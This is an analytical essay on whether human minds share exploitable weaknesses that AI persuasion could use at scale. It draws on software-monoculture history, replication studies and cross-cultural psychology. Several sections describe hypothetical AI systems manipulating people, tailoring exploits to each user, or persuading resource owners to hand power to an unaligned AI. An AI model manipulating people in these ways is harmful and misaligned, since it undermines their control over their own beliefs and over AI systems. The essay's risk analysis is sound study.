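# Are human minds a monoculture? The software-security argument applied to AI persuasion

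## The argument that human minds are a monoculture

In computer security, a software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its flaws. An attack that works on one of them will probably work on the others, as security researchers argued in a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance. Some writers on artificial intelligence now reason about people in the same way. Billions of humans share one cognitive architecture, meaning the basic machinery of perception, memory, learning and judgement. If an AI system found a way of talking to people that exploited a flaw in that machinery, it might work on nearly everyone, so a single discovery could compromise most of humanity at once.

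### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. A flaw can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack*, Mike Morgenstern's 2026 essay in Quillette, gives the example of a bug in FFmpeg, a free component that many programs use to handle video. The bug went unnoticed for sixteen years, although automated testing tools had hit it five million times, until Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day when the software's makers do not yet know about it and so have had no time to fix it.

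A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, but only from the copies that install it. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that roughly two-thirds of websites used at the time. Researchers released the patch on the day they announced the flaw, but by Morgenstern's account, 300,000 servers were still vulnerable two months later, and 91,000 were five years later.

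Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, including sermons, adverts and good advice. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Only manipulation looks much like a software exploit, since someone who changes her mind because she learned a true fact has not been attacked.

The persuasive effect of a message is the average difference it makes compared with a control group, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose people who read something irrelevant rate a policy at 50 on average, and people who read the message rate it at 54. The effect is 4 points, but that could mean everyone moved by 4 points, or that one reader in ten moved by 40 and the others did not move. Researchers call this variation between people heterogeneity. The monoculture argument depends mostly on heterogeneity, and nobody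 can infer it from the average.

### Five premises and what would refute them

The argument has five steps:

1. Identical systems share vulnerabilities.
2. Human minds are alike in the relevant ways.
3. Minds have vulnerabilities that persuasion can exploit.
4. A technique that works on some people transfers to most others.
5. An attacker can reach most people before defences adapt.

If all five hold, one discovery could compromise most of humanity at once, where "compromise" means getting people to believe or do things they would otherwise refuse.

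Premise 1 is close to true by definition for exact copies. It could fail in practice if identical programs often survived the same attack because of their settings or other software running on the machine.

People differ enormously in language, politics and temperament, but that alone does not refute premise 2. When Morgenstern had an AI model search his computer for FFmpeg, it found fifteen versions inside different programs. A flaw in a component shared by a video editor and a web browser threatens both, however different the programs are. Two people who disagree about everything may likewise share a mental mechanism that a persuader can exploit. To refute premise 2, a critic would have to show that the parts of the mind that determine whether a message persuades vary between people, for instance because people learn them from their surroundings.

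Premise 3 could fail in two ways. Persuasion might work only through reasons, evidence and trust, so that clever wording can't get a person to accept what she has good grounds to reject. Or the flaws might exist but be shallow, so that however hard developers trained a system for persuasiveness, its effects would level off after a few points. A prior question is whether "vulnerability" is the right word for something in a mind, since minds have no specification to violate.

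The monoculture argument depends most on premise 4, which does not follow from premise 3, though it is easy to assume it does. Every mind might have some weakness without any single weakness occurring in most minds, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening every lock. Researchers can test premise 4 by finding the technique that works best on one group, using it unchanged on a different group, and comparing the effects. If the effect disappears or reverses in the second group, premise 4 is false for that technique.

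One piece of evidence for transfer comes from image recognition, where an adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make an artificial neural network misread it. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk hosted by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that such manipulations also affect the human brain to some degree, and worries about "manipulative superstimuli" aimed at people. If a manipulation that works on a machine can also work on a person, it seems more likely that one that works on one person would work on another. But the reported effect holds only to some degree, and misreading a picture is very different from giving up a belief.

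Premise 5 concerns speed. A network attack doesn't need anyone's attention, whereas a persuader needs the target to read or listen, often more than once. The premise would fail if no single source could reach more than a small part of humanity, if people learned to discount a trick faster than it spread, or if the effects wore off before the attacker could use them.

The last two premises also multiply. To use invented numbers, if a technique reaches 70 per cent of people, a fifth of them have already learned to resist it, and it works on 60 per cent of the rest, then it compromises 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. Compromising a third of humanity would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but a third is not "most". So the argument can fail as stated even if the people who make it are right to worry.

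### Who has made the argument

The closest thing to a full statement of the argument is a 2023 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the writing on AI risk appears. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* calls the human brain "a kludge of spaghetti code" running outside the environment that shaped it, and concludes that the brain must have discoverable zero-days. The reasoning covers any evolved mind, including those of hypothetical aliens built from tentacles or crystals. The post is arguing for premise 3, on the grounds that natural selection leaves flaws and that someone can find them by observing millions of people through their devices.

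The post then describes a technique that "generally works on all humans who aren't already aware of it", regardless of intelligence. This claim restates premise 4. In the technique, called the "clown attack", a persuader discredits an idea by letting low-status people be the ones who voice it. The support is thin. The post cites no experiment, and one reader replied that the trick is old and that people can resist it. The exception for people who already know about the technique is also a large one. If awareness is enough to protect someone, then a widely read warning acts as a patch, and the argument depends on the race in premise 5.

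The same post also makes a different argument. It predicts that a social media platform running a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries many options and shifts towards whichever get results, will keep trying on each user until it finds something that works on that person. Most people could still end up compromised, but the attacker would need data on every target, and the similarity of human minds would matter much less. People would also be compromised one by one, which leaves time for somebody to notice.

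A commenter under the post objected that "thinking in terms of computers can mislead you". The commenter argued that a new software exploit is valuable because everyone is still vulnerable to it, and that fewer targets remain once defenders learn of it and issue a patch. Humans do not upgrade to "brain 2.1.8", so old techniques keep working, and an AI system can use the methods of demagogues, cult leaders and multi-level-marketing companies at scale without discovering anything new. Though the comment reads as an attack on the analogy, it strongly supports premise 5, since a population that never patches is worse off than the servers that went unpatched against Heartbleed for five years.

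It gives less support to premise 4. The commenter's largest example is Donald Trump's following, which the commenter puts at about 70 million devoted people. That is roughly a fifth of the American population. Even if manipulation explains the whole following, which many of those followers would dispute, the methods failed to convince most of the same audience.

In Quillette, Morgenstern starts from the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, playing one move that commentators took for a mistake. He infers that 2,500 years of human play had explored only a small part of the game, and suspects the same is true of persuasion. The economist George Loewenstein theorised in 1994 that headlines that provoke curiosity would have more impact, but formulas such as "You Won't Believe What Happens Next" emerged only in 2013, when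 the website Upworthy tested headlines on a massive scale. This is decent evidence that effective techniques can go undiscovered for a long time, though Upworthy's formulas were for getting clicks rather than changing beliefs.

He also argues for premise 5 on the grounds that an attacker needs only one hole, while a defender has to get every patch right. He writes that 99 per cent of the exploits Mythos had found were still unpatched in April 2026. The essay's other title, "There are Zero-Day Exploits for Your Mind", presupposes the monoculture step, since "your" could mean any reader.

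In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, jsteinhardt (May 2026) argues that AI safety should include cognitive security, meaning people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. jsteinhardt cites evidence that large language models are now as persuasive as humans on political issues, and that further training for persuasiveness makes them more so. Other evidence comes from people who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, some of whom had no history of mental illness. Another example is a fraud in which criminals used live deepfaked video to pose as the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee wired them 25.6 million dollars in 15 transactions.

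In the post, jsteinhardt expects more and more people to become vulnerable as AI systems improve, in the worst case everyone. That worst case amounts to the monoculture conclusion, but it rests on projected growth in AI capabilities, not on a claim that minds are alike. The Arup case would not support such a claim anyway, because the criminals had to build a deception around one company's staff, and it would have meant nothing to anyone outside the firm.

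In the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein also call the brain a complex system full of vulnerabilities. Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and AI, and Klein co-founded the Knowledge Futures Group. They compare today's clickbait and scams to guessing a password by trying every combination, and they expect future systems to predict when, why and for whom a message works. Read literally, this forecast describes personalisation, the fitting of a message to what is known about the recipient, which assumes that people differ.

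Two other parts of their article suggest the opposite. They describe a tactic of overload, in which a persuader floods people with fear and outrage until they have no energy for other subjects. This tactic depends on everybody's limited attention. They also propose a shared registry of manipulation techniques, modelled on the databases of known software flaws. Such a registry is of little use unless a technique recorded in one place will also appear and work in another. So they rely on premise 4 without stating it.

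Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, warned in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI systems "will be used to hack us". Here "us", like "your" in Morgenstern's title, refers to people in general. Only the 2023 post says outright that a single technique works on nearly everyone. Its example is the clown attack, for which it offers no measurements.

### Why it matters for the strategy-stealing assumption

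The argument threatens an assumption that some researchers use to reason about a future with powerful AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set it out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals humans do not share) could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". The name comes from game theory, where a player in certain symmetrical games can borrow any winning strategy an opponent might have. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources and have aligned AI to manage them can keep their share. But those resources offer little protection if an AI can change what their owners want. Christiano conceded something close to this in the comments, saying he was particularly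 worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". A monoculture would make the problem far worse, because many owners could be persuaded at once instead of one at a time while the others watched. *Risks from AI persuasion* also places the larger danger in a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense but lacks the wisdom to handle persuasion. A defender of the assumption can answer that aligned AI would screen its owner's messages and warn her of tricks. But the researcher Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that corrects them. This applies here too, because an owner who has already been persuaded could tell her AI to let the messages through.

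## Software monocultures and when diversity protects

The premise that identical systems share vulnerabilities comes from computer security, where specialists have argued since 2003 about how much damage shared flaws do and whether the benefits of variety among computers outweigh the drawbacks. The dispute matters for minds because people differ, which is the obvious objection to the monoculture argument. Computers differ too, and their differences have stopped some attacks but not others.

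### The 2003 report

In September 2003 seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a critique of Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that power supply, food distribution, air traffic control and banking all run on networked computers, so anyone who can disable enough of them at once can harm a whole country. An attacker might target a machine that is unique and indispensable, such as one that handles emergency calls, or start a cascade in which each captured machine attacks others. Geer and colleagues thought that advanced societies had largely protected their few indispensable machines by surrounding them with experts, but nobody can do that for every home and office computer.

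Cascades need similar targets. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. According to the research firm IDC, Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues therefore thought spare machines were no defence. A backup generator protects a hospital because two generators rarely break down on the same day, but whatever gets into one Windows computer will also get into the Windows spare.

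They borrowed their remedy, diversity, from farming. Farmers who grow more than one crop do not lose everything to the next blight, and a country that runs more than one operating system should not lose every computer to the next worm. Schneier, one of the seven, later gave the best-known example in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. Before the famine of 1845 to 1849, the Irish planted a single variety of potato, and the genetically identical plants succumbed to the same rot, whereas South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) adds the Gros Michel banana, which dominated the trade until a disease ruined it as a commercial crop. Growers replaced it with another monoculture, the Cavendish, which a variant of the same pathogen now threatens. Geer saw the same problem in software and said that an all-Linux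 monoculture "would be just as bad", as quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

Much of the report concerns Microsoft. Geer and colleagues argued that the company tied its programs together so tightly that customers could not leave, and that the resulting complexity caused flaws. They estimated that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors', based on a rule of thumb about code size and not on a count of flaws. A trade association critical of Microsoft published the report, and the next day Geer lost his job at a firm that did business with Microsoft. Readers at the time had trouble separating the charge that Windows was badly made from the charge that too many people used it. Only the second is a claim about monoculture, and it would hold even if Windows were well made.

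Slammer is the best-measured example of a cascade. It exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous July. The worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth partly from traffic sent to unused addresses. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, and it eventually infected at least 75,000. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many sites began to block that traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

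Sameness can also do damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its sensor, a program that watches for intrusions on customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, so the sensor read beyond the memory set aside for the input and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that no attacker could have exploited the bug. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices had gone down. That was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to firms that run critical services.

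One mistake by a trusted supplier disabled about a hundred times as many machines as Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer, without any machine infecting another. One of CrowdStrike's remedies was to release updates to one group of computers at a time, so that a fault shows up in a small group before it reaches the rest. The machines remain identical, but they no longer all receive each update at once.

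### What diversity buys

Suppose an organisation has 300 computers, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody exploits a given type of system and takes over every machine of that type. If all 300 are the same type, the organisation has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing them all. Now suppose it has 100 machines of each of three types, and an exploit for one type does not make an exploit for another more likely.

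| Machines lost in a year | One type | Three types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72.9% |
| 100 | never | 24.3% |
| 200 | never | 2.7% |
| 300 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average loss | 30 machines | 30 machines |

The chance of losing all three types is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The chance of losing at least one type, and so at least 100 machines, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1 per cent. The average loss is 30 machines in both cases, since 10 per cent of 300 equals three times 10 per cent of 100.

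Diversity has replaced a rare catastrophe with more frequent partial losses. Whether that is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of machines lost. An organisation that can get by on 100 machines but not on none should choose diversity. If every machine holds a copy of the same customer database, losing 100 is as bad as losing 300, and diversity has nearly tripled the risk.

The result also depends heavily on the three types failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each type's risk, one percentage point out of ten, comes from a component that all three types contain, just as many different programs contain FFmpeg. The chance of losing all 300 machines then rises about tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to a little over 1 per cent, even though nine-tenths of each type's risk is still separate.

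Diversity protects better when an attack spreads from machine to machine. Suppose each infected machine reaches two others before somebody cleans it up. If all machines are of one type, one infection leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round alone adds more than a thousand. If the machines are instead an equal, random mix of three types, and the worm works on only one type, each infected machine still reaches two others but infects only 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, machines on average. Successive rounds then average 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30 new infections, and the average outbreak ends after about three machines, including the first.

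When an infection spreads from machine to machine, diversity sharply reduces the average loss, because each machine of another type also shields its neighbours. Patched machines have the same effect. If every infected machine reaches two others, the outbreak shrinks once more than half of the machines are immune. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity, and Geer applied the term to computers in 2004.

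The calculation also casts doubt on the report's proposal that no operating system be allowed more than half of the machines in a critical industry or a government, a rule that Geer and colleagues wrote "would moot monoculture risk". If machines are split evenly between two types and each infected machine reaches two others, each infection leads to exactly one more on average, which is the border between growth and decline. If each infected machine reaches three others, the average is 1.5 and the worm spreads. The safe market share falls as the number of contacts rises, so no fixed limit is safe in every case.

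### The critics

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, denied that there was a monoculture to worry about. He wrote that his own computer was a "bewildering combination" of settings, patch levels, firewall rules and antivirus software, and that no other machine was quite like it. Geer quoted the passage in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), his side of a debate with Scott Charney of Microsoft. He replied that a monoculture requires "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", not identical machines, and that people may recognise the threshold only after they have crossed it.

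That definition is better than Ranum's, but it relies on a threshold that nobody can see beforehand, which makes it hard to dispute and hard to use. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* attributes the failure to carry the idea over from biology mostly to the lack of a way to measure software diversity. The spread calculation makes the threshold somewhat more concrete by tying it to the number of machines that each infected machine reaches.

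By 2010 Schneier had moved some way towards Ranum. He noted that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about one per cent. Some of the others had up-to-date antivirus software, sat inside locked-down networks, or differed in some other way that protected them. Storm's infection rate looks like weak support for the monoculture argument compared with Slammer's 90 per cent.

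The two percentages have different denominators, though. Slammer infected 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, a group that excludes those that were patched or did not run the database. Schneier was counting everyone who might conceivably have caught Storm. Ranum's local differences determine which machines are vulnerable, and an exploit may work on nearly all of those. The same ambiguity arises with people, because knowing that a technique works on almost every "susceptible" person tells us very little unless we also know how many people are susceptible.

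The more practical complaint was that diversity is expensive and can add security holes. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange of views a few months after the report, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to make buying and maintenance cheaper, rather than flying as many kinds as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst whose research note InternetNews reported, argued that a company with several operating systems would inherit the security holes of all of them. Sixteen of the 29 advisories that the Computer Emergency Response Team had issued the year before involved Linux or other open-source products. Schneier came to agree with much of this. Experts who lock down one system will often do better than less expert staff who run two, and an attacker who needs only one way into a network benefits from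 having more kinds of machine to try.

Gartenberg and Geer were mostly talking about different kinds of loss. Any breach hurts a company, so adding a second system raises its risk, just as the chance of losing at least 100 machines went up in the table. A government has to worry about everything failing at once. Geer's opponents seldom answered that concern, and Geer never denied that diversity is expensive. The argument that human minds are a monoculture is about the kind of loss Geer had in mind, since its conclusion concerns most of humanity rather than one person.

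Aucsmith's airline comparison also gives some support to diversity. On the Airbus A310, two different programs running on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Although the airline standardised its fleet, the manufacturer paid for diversity in a part whose failure could bring the aircraft down.

Schneier's remaining objection was that two systems hardly count as diversity. He argued that the South American potato had hundreds of varieties, and that "two is little better than one". Yet he had signed the report that proposed the 50 per cent cap, which two systems with equal shares would satisfy.

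### Programs that fail together

All of this assumes that different systems have different flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. Engineers of safety-critical systems had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong at once.

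For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

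Two or more of the 27 programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Faults shared by more than one program appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

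One part of the task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle they form, which is zero degrees if the points are in line, or 180 degrees if the middle point is the vertex. More than one student forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer that rounds. The students made these errors independently, because those parts of the problem were hard and people tend to make similar mistakes when they face the same difficulty. This result challenges the idea that separate upbringings give people separate weaknesses.

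Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating what it involved. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the shared faults.

AI coding agents have since made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents built on 23 language models and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected. Changing the programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 joint failures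 within each of the three languages, so nearly the same inputs must have caused joint failures in all of them.

Using separately written programs still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, as the theory assumed, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

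The two experiments suggest different causes of joint failure. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they had described came from ambiguity in the specification. The difference matters because a better specification would prevent failures caused by ambiguity, but only changing the problem itself would prevent the others. Both experiments also used random inputs, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which many systems fail, so shared failures that are rare in testing could be common in an attack.

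### Artificial diversity

An easier way to make computers differ is to have each one load its code at a random place in memory every time it starts. Many exploits work by sending a program to a particular piece of code, so the attacker has to know that code's address. In a true monoculture, the address is the same on every machine. With random loading, the same input sends most machines to the wrong address, and the program typically crashes without giving the attacker control. If there are 256 possible layouts and the attacker has to guess, each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding.

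Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code in a similar way. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006) reported that Geer, who had lost his job over the 2003 report, felt "total vindication". *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021) calls address-space randomisation probably the most widely deployed form of engineered diversity, and most of today's operating systems and programs enable it by default.

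Randomisation avoids most of Schneier's complaints, because a company needs only one set of experts, every machine runs the same software, and the number of variants is large. It works especially well against attacks like Slammer, which sent one small packet without waiting for a reply and so could not learn how its target was laid out.

Scrambling memory addresses leaves the flaw in every copy and varies only how an attacker must exploit it. An attacker who can learn a machine's layout before striking gets past the defence. Scrambling would not have saved CrowdStrike's customers either, because the crash itself was the harm.

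### When diversity protects

Diversity protects only if the vulnerabilities themselves differ, and visible variety is a bad guide to whether they do. Geer's example in 2004 was a wave of attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Products that looked unrelated turned out to depend on the same compiler for one very complicated part of the specification. Human immune systems, by contrast, vary at the point where parasites attack. The genes that determine which fragments of a parasite a person's immune system can recognise differ greatly between people, and Schrom and colleagues suggest that this may stop any parasite from becoming invisible to a large share of the population.

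A shared part is not always the weak part. Both sides of the 2003 and 2004 debates cited the citric acid cycle, which cells use to get energy. Aucsmith took it as evidence that nature also standardises. Geer replied in effect that organisms protect the genes for it more carefully than any others. Diversity can also fail to help when a variant is badly made, because it gives the attacker an easier way in. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found in simulations that such variants sometimes kept diversity from improving the security of a whole network.

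Diversity protects only if each variant also takes the attacker extra work. If an exploit for one system takes a month, exploits for three systems take three months, and many attackers will give up or settle for a third of the machines. Nimda's author got round this by building in five different ways to enter a computer. Charney had objected to the comparison with biology because a virus writer thinks and a mutating microbe does not. Geer answered that intention merely speeds evolution up. That is true, but a programmer, unlike a potato blight, can also study the next variety before reaching it. This protection therefore weakens as exploits take less work to produce. It vanishes if the attacker can produce a fresh one for every target with almost no effort, which is what some writers expect of AI systems that tailor their messages to each person.

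Finally, the collapse in the spread calculation happens only if an attack has to travel through similar neighbours, each of which reaches a few others. Machines infected with Slammer instead sent copies to random addresses all over the internet, and at the start each one infected about seven others a minute. Had the vulnerable machines been of three equally common types, with a worm that worked on only one, the rate would have been a little over two a minute. The doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 25, still too fast for administrators, who needed most of an hour to respond. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could also infect all the machines running rare software, in a population of fewer than 20,000, in under an hour. People had assumed that such a population was too sparse for a worm to find.

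The CrowdStrike update went straight from the supplier to each customer, so it did not spread from one computer to another. In such a case, computers of a different kind are safe themselves but don't protect the rest. Likewise, if one AI system spoke to each person directly, people who weren't susceptible to its persuasion wouldn't protect the others.

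## What human minds share and how they differ

Variety protected computers only when the parts an attacker used differed from one computer to another. Whether human minds are alike in the relevant ways therefore depends on which parts of the mind people share. Psychologists have investigated this by repeating the same experiments in many countries, and by studying people whose upbringing seems to have changed even what they see.

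### Three layers

Cognitive architecture covers less of a person than it may seem to. It helps to separate the architecture from the general tendencies people show when they use it, and both from what each person has acquired over their own life.

| Layer | Examples | Nearest thing in software |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Perception, limits on memory, the ability to learn | Identical code |
| General tendencies | Framing, loss aversion, belief that grows with repetition | How the code behaves on common inputs |
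| Contents | Beliefs, values, loyalties, language | Configuration and data |

Framing means that the wording of a choice affects what people choose, even when the outcomes are the same. An operation sounds better when people are told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they are told that 10 per cent die. Loss aversion means that losing 100 dollars feels worse than gaining 100 dollars feels good. Repeated claims also tend to seem truer.

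The middle layer is the hardest to classify. A tendency could follow directly from the machinery, like a bug in every copy of a program, or it could be a habit people pick up from similar surroundings, like a setting most administrators happen to choose. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing people who grew up in very different conditions.

Learning complicates the comparison with software, because two people can start with the same mental machinery and end up, as adults, with machinery that works differently. Children with the same capacity for language grow up speaking Norwegian in one place and Japanese in another, and what they learn affects what they hear. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, give the example of native Japanese speakers who cannot tell the English sounds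 r and l apart.

A message also has to get through all three layers. The survival figure can sway only a patient who reads the language, trusts the hospital enough to believe the number and has not already ruled out surgery on religious grounds. Even if everyone is susceptible to framing, the leaflet could still fail to persuade many readers.

### The same experiments in many countries

Most evidence for sameness concerns the middle layer. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings, some of them classics, to see how much the results depended on who took part. The 15,305 participants came from 36 countries and territories and formed 125 samples. Other researchers reviewed each procedure in advance. The team then gave each procedure to about half of the samples, so every finding was tested in roughly 60 of them.

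Fifteen of the 28 findings held up, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The size of an effect depended more on which effect was being studied than on the sample or setting. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online made very little difference. Klein and colleagues also found little difference between samples from more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies.

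This is evidence against the idea that each culture has its own set of biases, but it is weaker than it appears. Thirteen of the 28 findings did not replicate, and an effect that is absent everywhere varies little from place to place. The comparison of more and less WEIRD samples was an exploratory search for patterns, not a test of a prediction. Studies run in laboratories or on websites also probably reach few subsistence farmers or herders.

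The second large test concerned prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. They challenged the older view that people choose consistently by weighing each outcome by its probability, using a set of 20 choices, arranged into 13 contrasts, in which people's answers were inconsistent. One example is the certainty effect. Offered 3,000 dollars for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, many people take the 3,000. When both chances are divided by four, so that the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, many people switch to the 4,000. This is inconsistent because the second choice amounts to a one-in-four chance of facing the first, so anyone who took the 3,000 before should take it again.

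For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put the original prospect theory questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and the sums. The results matched the originals for 94 per cent of the questions, although some effects were weaker. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, and in some countries all of them did. Framing was among the effects they tested.

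An attacker who wanted a method of persuasion that works in most countries could reasonably start with these tendencies, but the study does not show that shared mental mechanisms produce them. People in all 19 countries use money and make bargains, and they may have learned similar habits from doing so.

### What a country's average hides

An average can be the same in every country and still describe only a minority of the people in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the two choices between 3,000 and 4,000 dollars, 70 per cent of a country's people take the certain 3,000 in the first and 60 per cent go for the 4,000 in the second. The country as a whole shows the certainty effect, but the share of individuals who switched could be as low as 30 per cent, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups (70 + 60 − 100), or as high as 60 per cent. So with these numbers, a bias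 that researchers find in every country could be missing in 40 to 70 per cent of the people in each.

Ruggeri and Alí had every participant answer every question, so they could see who switched. They reported variation within individuals as well as between countries, which suggests that a person who shows one of these biases may not show another. Many other experiments cannot reveal this because they give each wording to a different group. The researchers learn how much the groups differ, but not which people the wording affected.

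Differences between individuals can also be much larger than differences between countries. Suppose that scores on a test of susceptibility follow a bell curve in two countries, with equal spread, and that the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from their average). A person picked at random from the more susceptible country will then outscore one picked at random from the other only 58 per cent of the time. A persuader would learn almost nothing from somebody's nationality about whether a technique will work on that person.

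If an effect in *Many Labs 2* is about equally strong in Brazil and Belgium, the two populations are alike in that respect, but two Belgians may still respond differently. The monoculture argument requires individuals to be alike, and the comparisons people usually cite for it are between groups.

### The critique of Western samples

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists relied far too much on participants from affluent Western societies and presented the results as facts about humans. They popularised the word WEIRD for such samples. Part of their complaint is that if a bias has been tested only in a few rich countries, nobody knows whether other people have it. This does not show that they lack it, and the two large replications have since filled some of the gap.

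Their leading example went further, because it seemed to show a difference in the lowest layer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one looks like a double-headed arrow and the other has fins that spread outwards. Most people who grew up in Western cities see the line with the outward fins as longer. Researchers lengthen the arrow line until people call it longer half the time, and the percentage added is the strength of the illusion.

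In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published results from more than a dozen societies, mostly in Africa, on the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes two equal lines look unequal. For adults in Evanston, Illinois, one line had to be 19 per cent longer than the other before the two looked equal. For San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert the figure was 1 per cent, which is almost no illusion, and few of the South African mine workers in another sample showed much of it. The Evanston adults differed significantly from every other group.

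The usual explanation was that people who grow up around carpentered walls, boxes and tables learn to see certain angles as nearer or farther corners, so they misread the fins on the page as corners too. On this account, people who grow up without such corners never learn to see angles this way.

McCauley and Henrich used these results against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that perception runs in units largely sealed off from a person's beliefs. Fodor's favourite evidence was that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even after a person measures the lines. McCauley and Henrich accepted that nobody can think the illusion away on the spot, but argued that experience over the first two decades of life affects how strongly people see it, and in some societies whether they see it at all. Children's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of adults in the same society, so most of the effect must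 be in place by the age of eleven. They also suggested that most people in history probably did not see the illusion.

If that is right, it weakens the strongest part of the monoculture argument, because minds that share neither beliefs nor basic ways of seeing have little in common for an attacker to exploit.

### The case against a cultural illusion

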